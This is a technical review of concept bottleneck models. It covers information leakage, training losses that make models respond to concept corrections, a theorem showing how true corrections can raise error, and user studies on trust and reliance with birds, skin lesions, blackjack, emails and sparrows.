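Espinosa Zarlenga starts from these incomplete sets. If the listed concepts leave out something the label depends on, a model must get it from the photograph or do without it. He compared the two options on the bird task with 22 concepts. Before any corrections, an independently trained CBM reached 47.6% accuracy, while a Hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units, trained with the loss described below, reached 73.3%. They predicted the concepts about equally well, with mean AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7% respectively. After many corrections, the hybrid also did better than the independent model with all its concepts corrected, so it must have been using information outside the concepts.

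Language models and image-text models can now propose concepts automatically, but he doesn't expect that to solve the problem. The resulting CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are also incomplete.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual $R_i$, which it doesn't. Let $R$ be all the residuals, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "all concepts except $i$".

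*Sufficiency* requires that

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C).$$

The residuals must contain everything the photograph shows about the species beyond the listed concepts. For example, if tail shape helps identify the species but nobody labelled it, the residuals must encode it.

*Localisation* requires that

$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

The right side measures how much information the true wing colour gives about the species when the other true concepts are already known. The left side measures how much the model's correctable wing value gives, given the rest of the model's representation. In the earlier tern model, the left side would be zero because a side channel held a second copy of the wing colour, so the wing value added nothing. That model fails the test whenever the true wing colour is informative.

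Both conditions describe the information available to the label predictor, but the predictor may not use it. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a Hybrid CBM may satisfy both conditions and still barely respond to corrections. He presents benign leakage as necessary for a model with incomplete concepts to be both accurate and correctable, and he relies on training to make the model respond to corrections.

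### What the loss L_int trains

The loss he proposes is the task loss after a user has corrected every concept:

$$L_\text{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}^{(\text{all})}),\, y\big)\big],$$

where $\hat{c}^{(\text{all})}$ is the model's full representation, residuals included, with all the true concept values written in. It needs one more pass through the label predictor, which lengthened the training of a CEM by about 10%. Independent training is the limiting case in which $L_\text{int}$ outweighs everything else.

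A short proof connects $L_\text{int}$ to sufficiency. Assume that a full correction leaves the label predictor with exactly the true concepts $C$ and the residuals $R$, that the task loss is cross-entropy, and that the label predictor is flexible enough to learn the true label probabilities. For any fixed encoder, the lowest achievable loss is then

$$H(Y \mid C,R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C).$$

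The encoder can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, so it can lower the loss only by raising $I(Y;R \mid C)$. Sufficiency means that $I(Y;R \mid C)$ is as large as possible.

He has no such proof for localisation. He hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections write it is simpler than learning to encode it again elsewhere. To test the effect, he took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer, and trained it with $L_\text{int}$ as though those units were concepts. The network became responsive to corrections. The chosen units also came to predict their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%, although no loss had compared them with concept labels.

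Explaining that striking result doesn't require a general preference for simplicity. Whenever training sets a unit to the true concept value, it encourages the label predictor to put weight on that unit. The ordinary task loss can then push the encoder to produce similar values for the unit when nobody corrects it.

On the same bird task, adding a strong $L_\text{int}$ made three previously unresponsive models respond to corrections: a jointly trained CBM that stores logits, a CEM without RandInt, and the hybrid with 500 unlabelled units. With all 112 concepts, the same kinds of model had responded at least a little even without it. He saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, on the animals with 9 of their 85 concepts, on birds with all 312 noisy attributes, and on SUN, a set of scenes in 717 classes. On SUN he also tested a version that randomly dropped 75% of the residual units during training,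 to stop the model from memorising the roughly 20 images in each class.

On the animal task, however, jointly trained CBMs that store probabilities started with higher accuracy than independent ones with $L_\text{int}$ added, but lost accuracy as their concepts were corrected. Corrections overwrite any information these models have leaked into their concept values, and Marcou and colleagues found that a linear classifier given only the nine true values reaches 76.2% accuracy. So $L_\text{int}$ can't prevent a loss of accuracy when a correction erases information the model needs.

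Espinosa Zarlenga also rejects the complaint that users can't follow a leaky model's reasoning, arguing that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions. This doesn't seem to hold for a label predictor that receives only the listed 0s and 1s, because the list fully explains its predictions, even poor ones. He accepts that leakage can make corrections fail under distribution shift, but sets aside the wider safety concern as a general weakness of neural networks. Leakage poisoning is more specific, since it affects models whose concept vectors keep information from the shifted photograph.

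### Harm on the way to a good result

$L_\text{int}$ covers only the case where every concept is correct. An invented model with two concepts shows what can go wrong when only some have been corrected. As before, $\eta(S)$ is the expected loss after correcting the concepts in $S$ minus the expected loss with no corrections.

| Concepts corrected | Loss | Harm $\eta(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0 |
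| concept 1 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| concept 2 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| both | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The loss is lower after both corrections than before any, so this model has no endpoint harm. Correcting concept 2 and then concept 1 lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.15 and then to 0.05. In the opposite order, the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.35 before falling to 0.05, and a user who has time for only one correction may stop at 0.35. $L_\text{int}$ would be 0.05 for this model, even if the loss after correcting only concept 1 were 3.5.

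With two concepts there are four possible states. With 50 there are $2^{50}$, about a thousand trillion, and $L_\text{int}$ covers one.

### Theorem 1: a true correction that misleads the model

Before turning to $L_\text{int}$, Verghese and colleagues ask whether sufficiency and localisation rule out harm. They work with a Hybrid CBM whose side channel $Z$ stays fixed during corrections, and measure how far it is from meeting each condition:

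$$\Delta_S = \big|I(Y;X \mid C) - I(Y;Z \mid C)\big|,$$

$$\Delta_{L,i} = \big|I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}) - I(Y;\hat{C}_i \mid Z, \hat{C}_{-i})\big|.$$

Their Theorem 1 says that for every $p$ between 0 and ½ and every $n > 0$, there is a finite data-generating process, with a concept representation and a side channel, for which all of the following hold:

- The predicted concept is wrong with probability $p$.
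- Localisation holds exactly, while the gap in sufficiency is $\Delta_S = h(p)$, where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$.
- The label prediction is wrong with probability $p$.
- Replacing the predicted concept with its true value, while $Z$ stays fixed, raises the expected squared loss by at least $np$.

Since $h(p)$ goes to zero as $p$ does, a model can come arbitrarily close to sufficiency while satisfying localisation exactly. Even then, a true correction can do arbitrarily large harm to its predictions, because $n$ has no upper limit.

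The proof constructs an example. Let $C$ be a labelled concept, say whether the wing is black, and let $U$ be an unlabelled one, say whether the tail is forked. Both are independent fair coin flips. The label is a number, $Y = C + bU$ with $b = \sqrt{n+1}$. The encoder gets the wing wrong with probability $p$, and the side channel doesn't store the tail directly. It stores whether the tail value differs from the *predicted* wing value:

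$$Z = \hat{C} \oplus U,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The label predictor reverses this to recover the tail, and predicts $f(c,z) = c + b\,(c \oplus z)$.

Without a correction, the predictor always recovers the tail, even when the wing is wrong, because it decodes $Z$ with the same wing value that the encoder used. A wrong wing therefore produces a squared error of 1, and the expected loss is $p$. When a birder corrects a wrong wing, the predictor decodes $Z$ with the true value, but the encoder computed $Z$ from the false one, so the predictor gets the tail wrong. The error becomes $b$, the expected loss becomes $b^2p$, and the harm is $(b^2-1)p = np$.

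For example, when $p = 0.01$ and $n = 99$, $b$ is 10. Correcting the wing then raises the expected loss from 0.01 to 1, even though the side channel is missing only about 8% of the information it should hold about the tail.

The harm can be "arbitrarily large" only in absolute terms, because it grows with $b$, and so does the spread of the label. The variance of $Y$ is $(1+b^2)/4$, and a short calculation (not in the paper) shows that the harm in this construction is always less than $4p$ times that variance. With $p = 0.01$, the harm is less than 4% of the variance, and this share goes to zero as sufficiency becomes exact. The theorem also leaves open what happens when both conditions hold exactly, since $\Delta_S$ is zero in this construction only if $p$ is zero, and then there's nothing to correct.

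The theorem also contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga less directly than it first appears to. He had already written that the two conditions alone don't make a model correctable, because that also depends on the label predictor. The theorem shows that corrections can do harm even when the label predictor is the best possible one for uncorrected inputs, with its outputs rounded to the nearest possible label. Retraining it on corrected inputs wouldn't remove the harm. With this side channel, the lowest possible expected loss is $p(1-p)$ before the correction and $b^2p(1-p)$ after it, so the harm comes from how the encoder stores the tail.

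A sensible encoder would set $Z = U$, so correcting the wing would remove all the error. This harmless design has a sufficiency gap of zero and a localisation gap of $h(p)$, while the harmful design has the same values swapped. (This comparison isn't in the paper either.) A developer could not identify the safe design from the sum of the two gaps, but could from $L_\text{int}$, because the loss after correction is zero for the harmless design and large for the harmful one.

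So Theorem 1 is an argument against using sufficiency and localisation as a safety test, but not against training with $L_\text{int}$. Its setting also has only one labelled concept, so any correction is a full one. Verghese and colleagues point out that the same mechanism can operate at any step in a sequence of corrections, but experiments are needed to show how often partial corrections still make predictions worse after training with $L_\text{int}$.

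### Penalising each harmful step

They propose an additional loss. Let $\ell_S$ be the task loss on one photograph after correcting the concepts in $S$. For a further concept $i$,

$$L_\text{mono} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big].$$

The penalty for a correction is the amount by which it raises the loss, or zero if the loss falls or stays the same. If no single correction raises the loss, no sequence of corrections can raise it.

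The two-concept example has four possible steps, and only the step from no corrections to correcting concept 1 alone raises the loss. If the figures were for a single photograph, that step would raise the loss by 0.15.

Training can't check every step in a model with many concepts, so it samples them:

1. Draw the number of concepts already corrected, uniformly from 0 to $k-1$.
2. Shuffle the concepts, and let $S$ be the first ones in the shuffled list, up to that number.
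3. Let $i$ be the next concept in the list.
4. Compute the loss before and after correcting $i$, and penalise any rise.

The experiments used five such steps per batch of training data, and sampling more brought little further benefit.

$L_\text{mono}$ takes the maximum before averaging over photographs, so a rise on one photograph can't cancel out a fall on another. This makes it stricter than $\eta$, which averages over photographs first.

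The label predictor could also satisfy $L_\text{mono}$ in unhelpful ways. If training were free to change the concept predictions, it might make them less accurate just to smooth the effect of corrections. Verghese and colleagues therefore apply a stop-gradient, which treats the predicted concepts as constants when computing this loss, so that $L_\text{mono}$ trains only the side channel and the label predictor. In their synthetic experiments, concept error rose significantly without it. The stop-gradient does nothing about a model that ignores its concepts altogether, for which $L_\text{mono}$ is zero. That is one reason to combine it with $L_\text{int}$:

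$$L = L_Y + \lambda_c L_C + \lambda_\text{int} L_\text{int} + \lambda_\text{mono} L_\text{mono}.$$

### Results on synthetic data

The synthetic task has five labelled concepts and between 2 and 15 unlabelled ones. All are continuous, and a noisy weighted sum of them determines a yes-or-no label. A setting $\omega$ controls how much the label depends on the unlabelled concepts. Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 small Hybrid CBMs with different weights on the two losses. With only five labelled concepts, they could test all 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts and all 120 orders of correction.

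With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Adding $L_\text{int}$ made full correction beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding $L_\text{mono}$ as well cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. $L_\text{mono}$ alone reduced endpoint harm less than $L_\text{int}$ did. At moderate weights, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

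Models whose labels depended more on unlabelled concepts had more endpoint harm and more harmful orders. The size of the largest partial harm was unrelated to $\omega$, so incompleteness made harmful states more common here but did not make the worst ones worse.

### Results on birds, and how large the harm is

For the bird experiment, they took image features from CLIP, the image-text model, without retraining it, and drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes. On each set they trained three Hybrid CBMs with 32 unlabelled units, then corrected concepts in the same 512 random orders for all three models. A dash marks a value that the paper gives only as a plot.

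| Training | Endpoint harm | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful state | Accuracy before correction | Concept error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual losses | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% | 0.1410 |
| With $L_\text{int}$ | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% | 0.1558 |
| With $L_\text{int}$ and $L_\text{mono}$ | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% | 0.1461 |

The loss in accuracy is negligible. Concept error rose by about 10% with $L_\text{int}$, and adding $L_\text{mono}$ reversed about two thirds of that rise. As one would expect, harm was greater on all three measures for concept sets that explained less of the label. But even the most informative sets were far from complete, so the experiment can't show how much harm from partial corrections remains with a complete set.

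These harms are much smaller than the percentages make them seem. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right species, so a rise of 0.0054 multiplies that probability by about 0.995. If the probability were 0.500, the largest partial harm would lower it to 0.497. With $L_\text{mono}$, it would stay at 0.500 after rounding.

The paper counts an order as harmful if any intermediate state has an average harm above $10^{-8}$, so even a rise far too small to notice is enough. The benefits are tiny too. After $L_\text{int}$ training, correcting all 50 concepts would move the same probability from 0.500 to about 0.501. When corrections have so little effect on average, the loss stays close to its starting value, so it isn't surprising that in most orders it rises above that value at one of the 49 intermediate states. A model whose predictions improved substantially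 with corrections might have far fewer harmful orders.

Espinosa Zarlenga had made hybrids highly responsive with the same loss, but these models gained little. The labels are a likely reason. His main bird task used concepts cleaned by majority vote within each species, while the October experiment used the original labels for each image. Shin and colleagues had found that random corrections with uncleaned bird labels don't reduce the error at all. The weight on $L_\text{int}$ was also lower, at 1 compared with 5 for his hybrid.

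However, $\eta$ is an average over 2,374 test photographs, so it can hide large harm to a few of them. Verghese and colleagues penalise harm to individual photographs in training but report only averages in testing, so it's unknown how bad the worst cases are, or how much $L_\text{mono}$ helps with them. Their largest partial harm is a maximum over only the sampled orders, so some untested states may well be worse.

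### How much correction each method trains on

RandInt also exposes a model to partly corrected concepts, so it might reduce partial harm. The table compares the three methods on a model with 50 concepts. The RandInt figures follow from its binomial sampling at the usual probability of 0.25.

| | RandInt | $L_\text{int}$ | $L_\text{mono}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts corrected | 12.5 on average | always 50 | any number from 0 to 50 |
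| Chance that a draw starts from two or fewer | about 1 in 11,500 | none | 6% |
| Chance that a draw includes all 50 | below $10^{-30}$ | certain | 2% |
| What it penalises | label error after the corrections | label error after the corrections | a rise in label error from one more correction |

Espinosa Zarlenga interprets RandInt as an implicit way of minimising $L_\text{int}$. With many concepts, the approximation can only be loose. RandInt trains on partly corrected states that $L_\text{int}$ never includes, which could make it better at preventing harm from partial corrections, but few of those states have only one or two corrections. RandInt also has no term that compares a state with the one before it, so a model can predict reasonably well in every state it is trained on and still get slightly worse from one state to the next.

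No experiment has settled this. Verghese and colleagues report results only for Hybrid CBMs, none of them trained with RandInt. They compare their method with IntCEM only in words, noting that $L_\text{mono}$ needs no learned policy for choosing corrections and does not change the concept predictions. The lack of IntCEM results matters because IntCEM's training sequences include partial corrections. A CEM would also be a different test from a Hybrid CBM, because correcting one of its concepts swaps a whole vector and leaves no separate side channel.

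RandInt and $L_\text{mono}$ both choose concepts at random, whereas a user may follow a rule. Random choices can also split a group of concepts, such as the wing colours, in ways no user would. Some of the measured harm may come from these splits. Verghese and colleagues suggest sampling plausible states more often and testing other rules for choosing concepts.

### Letting the side channel change

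Theorem 1 and the October experiments both keep the side channel fixed while concepts change. In Marcou and colleagues' Residual Stochastic CBM, also from October, a correction updates the side channel through a learned covariance. This seems to address the problem directly, since the side channel no longer has to keep a value that matched the old mistake.

Spreading a correction through the covariance wouldn't help with the construction in Theorem 1. The predicted concept and the side channel are statistically independent there, and the tail can be determined only from both together. Their covariance is zero, so the correction would not change the side channel.

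On real images, training with $L_\text{int}$ raised accuracy on the incomplete bird task from 64.4% to 68.2% even before any correction, but made no difference on the incomplete animal task. With the complete set of animal concepts, the model did not reach 100% accuracy even after full correction, although a linear classifier does so from the true concepts alone.

Accuracy generally rose with more corrections, but the published curves average over random choices of concepts and three training runs, and the paper doesn't measure harm along individual orders. The average could rise even if some concepts interacted like those in the invented two-concept model above. Correcting one concept at random in that model gives an average loss of 0.25, but the curve for a larger model wouldn't show this dip if correcting most of the other concepts helped. Spreading a correction can also do harm, because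 a true answer about one concept can push an unlabelled value in the wrong direction. $L_\text{mono}$ could penalise that too, since it depends only on the loss before and after each correction, but neither paper tests the combination.

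## Whether responsiveness justifies user trust

Nearly every experiment so far has simulated its users. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nevertheless presented some of their 2022 results as evidence about user trust, which they measured by a CEM's task accuracy after simulated corrections, with no real users. Their paper credits concept-based explanations with building trust, but for the idea of trust it cites Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, who disagrees. Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people need to be able to run the model themselves.

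### Shen's argument

Shen treats a model as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. To trust it is to expect it to do a specific job, which he calls a contract. A contract names the data, the measures of performance and the standard for success. A birder's contract might be "on photographs from my local marsh, the model names the right species at least 90% of the time". She judges whether the model will meet it from "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. If $\mathcal{B}$ is all the certificates she has, the model's trustworthiness on this contract is

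$$P(\text{the model meets the contract} \mid \mathcal{B}).$$

The argument then goes as follows:

1. A contract concerns only what the model does on some data and tasks.
2. Anyone who can run the model at will, on any data and any task, can measure what it does.
3. Running the model is therefore sufficient for evaluating trust, and seeing inside it is unnecessary.
4. Seeing inside a complex model without running it is not enough. Programmers test their code as well as reading it, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of how it works.
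5. For such models, running them is therefore necessary.

The first three steps follow almost directly from Shen's definitions. The last two support a weaker claim than the one in his title, because he accepts that inside knowledge can be enough when the model and the contract are simple, and he argues for necessity only on "many real problems".

"Sufficient" also means only that people can find out whether a model deserves trust, which Shen admits can take enormous effort. It takes labelled data too. A birder with no labelled photographs from her marsh could run the model all day without learning how often it is right there. Shen says interpretability can help in such cases, especially by exposing faults. For example, if people can see that a model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they can predict without a large test set that it will fail on sauce without spoons.

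### Whether simulated corrections count as interaction

Accuracy after simulated corrections partly fits Shen's account. Researchers measure it by running the model, so it is a behaviour certificate. Shen wants developers to prepare certificates for users who can't produce their own.

The usual test measures only a model's accuracy on test photographs when an infallible expert supplies the concepts. A birder wants to know whether the label will improve when she corrects the two or three concepts she happens to notice in her own photographs. Verghese and colleagues point out that users can't be expected to check hundreds of concepts, so real corrections will usually be partial. As earlier sections showed, a model can do well on the usual test and still recover poorly on noisy images, or get worse after the first few true corrections.

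The measure also credits the model for the expert's work. If an ordinary network meets the birder's contract more often without help, Shen would call it more trustworthy than the CEM, however well the CEM responds to corrections.

### Felt trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Shen distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. A user study also has to look at reliance, meaning what people do with the model's advice, and each of the three needs separate evidence.

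| | What it is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Felt trust | the user's belief that the model works well | questionnaires |
| Trustworthiness | how likely the model is to do a specified job | tests on the data, users and corrections that the job involves |
| Appropriate reliance | following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong | users' decisions, split by whether the model was right |

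How often users agree with a model doesn't measure whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and two users each agree with it on 80. One follows it on exactly the 80 it gets right and overrides it on the other 20, so she answers every question correctly. The other follows it on all 20 of its mistakes and on only 60 of its correct answers, so he scores 60%.

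Shen therefore wants developers to aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. He blames the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 partly on pilots who kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed, and the wreck of the Costa Concordia on a captain who departed from the computer's route. He also cites experiments in which people relied more on transparent models than on black boxes, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes. Showing users a list of sensible-looking concepts could have the same effect.

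### When the user knows less than the model

Suppose the encoder gets 95% of the 112 bird concepts right and the birder gets 90% right. The model starts with an average of 5.6 wrong concepts per photograph. If the birder overwrites 20 concepts at random, the expected number rises to 6.6, and if she overwrites all of them, it rises to 11.2.

If the user's mistakes are independent of the model's, each time she overwrites a concept she has a 4.5% chance of fixing a mistake ($0.05 \times 0.9$) and a 9.5% chance of introducing one ($0.95 \times 0.1$), so she adds about two errors for each one she removes. Changing only the concepts she disagrees with doesn't help, because overwriting a value she agrees with changes nothing. She would disagree with the model on 14% of the concepts and be right in about a third of those cases.

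This damage affects the label more in a responsive model. In the earlier invented example comparing curves, wrong answers lower the accuracy of the responsive model B far more than that of the unresponsive model A. Model B would score higher on the 2022 paper's measure of trust, but it is a worse choice for a careless user.

The result changes if the birder can tell which concepts she is likely to get right. Suppose she is sure about half of the concepts and gets 99% of those right, but only 81% of the rest, still averaging 90%. If she overwrites only the half she is sure about, and the model is equally accurate on both halves, concept accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. The responsive model now benefits more, because responsiveness helps when she is more accurate than the model on the concepts she changes.

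A good rule for choosing questions can help for the same reason. If the model gives a concept a well-calibrated probability of 0.5, it will be wrong about half the time, so a birder who is right 90% of the time is much more accurate. But she may be less accurate on such concepts, because a shadow that makes a concept hard for the model to predict can also make it hard for her to identify.

### Users who are unsure

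A user who isn't sure can give a probability instead of a yes or no. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested how CBMs and CEMs perform when simulated users do this. In one task, the models added handwritten digits, and a setting $\delta$ varied the concept labels from fully certain at 0 to random at 1. In the other, they used 13 concepts to predict from chest X-rays whether a patient had no findings.

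Even low uncertainty made corrections much less effective in models trained on labels without uncertainty. In the digit task, $\delta$ also controls how much the digits blend together, so some of the drop may come from harder images. But corrections also became less effective on the X-rays, where only the labels changed.

After half the concepts had been corrected with an uncertainty of 0.4 or 0.6, a CEM trained on concept labels with an uncertainty of 0.2 or 0.4 did better than one trained on certain labels, though too much uncertainty in training did harm. RandInt inserts the true labels, which are normally 0s and 1s, so by itself it doesn't train a model on uncertain corrections.

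Part of the problem is that the user's answer overwrites the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9, and the birder, looking at a distant tern, says 0.6. Both think the wing is probably black, but her answer lowers the value to 0.6. If the two judgements were independent and the concept were true of half the photographs, combining them would give odds of $9 \times 1.5 = 13.5$ to 1, or a probability of 0.93. Collins and colleagues leave open how best to combine a user's uncertainty with the model's.

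Real uncertainty is also hard to record. The people who labelled CUB marked each group of concepts as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and an implementer has to turn those words into numbers. If someone says a wing is "probably" black, the remaining probability might belong entirely to grey or be spread over every other colour. Collins and colleagues therefore collected new labels, CUB-S, in which people gave probabilities for the individual options.

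### Learning when to ask for help

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the model decide when to hand a question to a fallible person. Each concept predictor has one extra output, which means "ask the human", and so does the label predictor. For each concept or label, the ideal loss is

$$\begin{cases} 1 \text{ if the model is wrong, otherwise } 0 & \text{when the model answers} \\ \lambda + (1 \text{ if the human is wrong, otherwise } 0) & \text{when it asks,} \end{cases}$$

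where $\lambda$ is the cost of asking. This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the concept-loss weight in earlier sections.

On a typical concept in the example above, the expected loss is 0.05 if the model answers and $0.10 + \lambda$ if it asks the birder, so it should never ask. If glare cuts the model's accuracy on "black wing" to 60% while the birder stays at 90%, the expected loss from answering rises to 0.40, and asking is better for any $\lambda$ below 0.30. This works like the selective user described earlier, except that the model chooses which concepts to ask about.

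This loss can't be minimised directly because it jumps between values, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute that rewards the model for the right answer and for asking the human on examples where the human was right. They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the ideal loss if the parts of the model don't share trainable weights. Training needs a record of the human's answers, so a model trained on one expert's mistakes may ask a different expert the wrong questions.

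The experiments still largely simulate the human experts. On synthetic data, the simulated experts are right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. On bird photographs, their answers about concepts reflect the annotators' stated uncertainty, but the experiment assumes that they always know the species. On a set of small photographs, the image labels come from real people, but the experiment assumes perfect answers about the concepts.

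One of their results also bears on the CEM paper's measure of trust. When the penalty for asking was below 0.05 on the synthetic data, the system handed every final label to the human expert, so its 100% accuracy was entirely the expert's. High accuracy with human help may therefore be weak evidence about the model unless the amount of help is also reported.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

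Few studies have tested CBMs with human users. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* as the first study of how people work with a CBM on a joint task. But they mention an earlier document recommender, inspired by CBMs, in which participants' edits to their concept profiles improved recommendations by 20–47%.

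In the first study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or a benign growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. They were helped by a model that was right on seven of the ten. It showed 22 clinical concepts with sliders, and moving a slider updated the model's diagnosis. In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose test accuracy was either 98.9% or 81.3%, and half of them had sliders.

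The dermatology experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Only 14 of the 93 changes they made with the sliders altered the model's diagnosis. Among blackjack players with the less accurate model and no other explanations, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who ignored them. With the more accurate model, slider users did slightly worse than those who ignored them (83.8% against 86.6%). Each of these two groups had 13 players before being split by slider use. Across the whole study, using the sliders had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but merely showing the concepts raised it significantly.

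People's changes usually improved the concepts but not the model's label. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the model rely on different concepts. The model's training may also be a cause, since Shin and colleagues found that even perfect corrections can raise the error on these skin images.

Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a proxy for trust. The dermatology experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they changed no concepts. When they changed some, they had agreed with its initial diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Since the model was 70% accurate, the researchers inferred that people who made no corrections trusted it too much and that corrections helped calibrate trust.

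The data don't support that conclusion. The 65.6% comes from about 32 diagnoses in which someone moved a slider, and the 81.8% from the other 88. People are more likely to move a slider when they already disagree with the model, which would produce the same gap even if corrections had no effect on trust. The model may also have been more than 70% accurate on the cases where nobody moved a slider. After the corrections, agreement with the model's final diagnosis was still 65.6%. The paper's reported rise to 78.1% counts agreement with any diagnosis the model showed at any point.

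### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger studies, with a total of 705 participants after exclusions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

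The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions and measured average accuracy in each. The conditions were no help, the model's label only, the label with six concepts, and the label with six concepts that the participant could switch on and off.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
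| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

People did better when they could see concepts than when they had no model. Being able to correct the concepts as well made no difference for emails and a difference of one point for sparrows (third and fourth rows). The three kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other in either study.

The paper's case for corrections rests on the participants who used them. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy in the editable condition to 86% on sparrows, significantly above the label-only group. But people who choose to edit may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it can't be the whole explanation because the same exclusion made no difference to the email results. This reply is weak because extra care might help more with sparrows, where anyone who looks closely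 can see the answer.

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but the rates differed between tasks. On emails they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, and on sparrows 33% and 5%. A simple calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows why this matters. Let $e$ be the share of concepts the model got wrong. Changing a yes-or-no value either fixes an error or creates one, so on emails the changes improve the list only if

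$$0.22\,e > 0.09\,(1-e),$$

which requires $e$ to be above 29%. On sparrows, 13% is enough.

Participants made an average of 6.9 changes to the 60 email concepts they saw and 9.6 to the 60 sparrow concepts. If they changed each of these concepts only once and kept the change, the model got roughly 19% of the email concepts and 39% of the sparrow concepts wrong. With emails, people would then have introduced more errors than they fixed, while with sparrows they would have fixed about four times as many as they introduced. This would help explain why sparrow judgements were more accurate when people edited concepts (88% against 79%) and email judgements were not (82% against 83%). "Striped chest" is also much easier to check than "time pressure" in an email, so some of the apparent email errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

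The researchers recorded whether the model was right on each item, so their data also provide some evidence about appropriate reliance. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. When it misjudged a sparrow, people who edited concepts were right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone who had the option to edit.

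Reported trust didn't follow the same pattern. In both studies, the three groups with a model did not differ significantly on an eight-item questionnaire. Once the researchers excluded people who never edited, those who did were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could beat a novice. The system scored 80% on the test items, while the average unaided participant scored 73% and 76%. So on sparrows, the people who benefited most from the model rated it slightly lower, and a questionnaire alone would have made the model look worse for it.

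Neither paper lists decision time among its measures, so it isn't clear whether any gain in accuracy was worth the effort. Bogani and colleagues trained their models independently, and Furby and colleagues do not mention random corrections in training. No known study has compared people using models trained with and without RandInt. Such a study would need two models with similar accuracy before correction, the same items for both, and a group that can see the concepts but not change them. It would also have to separate right corrections from wrong ones, because RandInt might increase the effect of both.

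### Responsiveness as a test of how a model uses its concepts

Users can still learn something valuable from a model's response to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this response an operational test of whether the model uses its concepts correctly. Unlike concept accuracy and label accuracy, this test can expose a side channel that bypasses the concepts. He adds that corrections let an expert supply information before the model has made any mistake, as when a radiologist tells it that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

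The test is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes, because the concept values of a model that passes may still contain leaked information. If the species depends on the wing colour but the prediction never changes with it, the birder should stop treating the concept list as an explanation of the prediction. Shen thinks interpretability is best at providing this kind of evidence.

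A birder can run this test herself, so it is closer to Shen's idea of interaction than a published curve is. Many of Furby and colleagues' participants seem to have done this. The researchers classed 160 of the blackjack players' 243 changes as "feature adjustments", in which a player moved a slider more than once or left it at an intermediate value, and the other 83 as attempts to correct an error. With the more accurate model, which made few errors to correct, 73 of 84 changes were feature adjustments.
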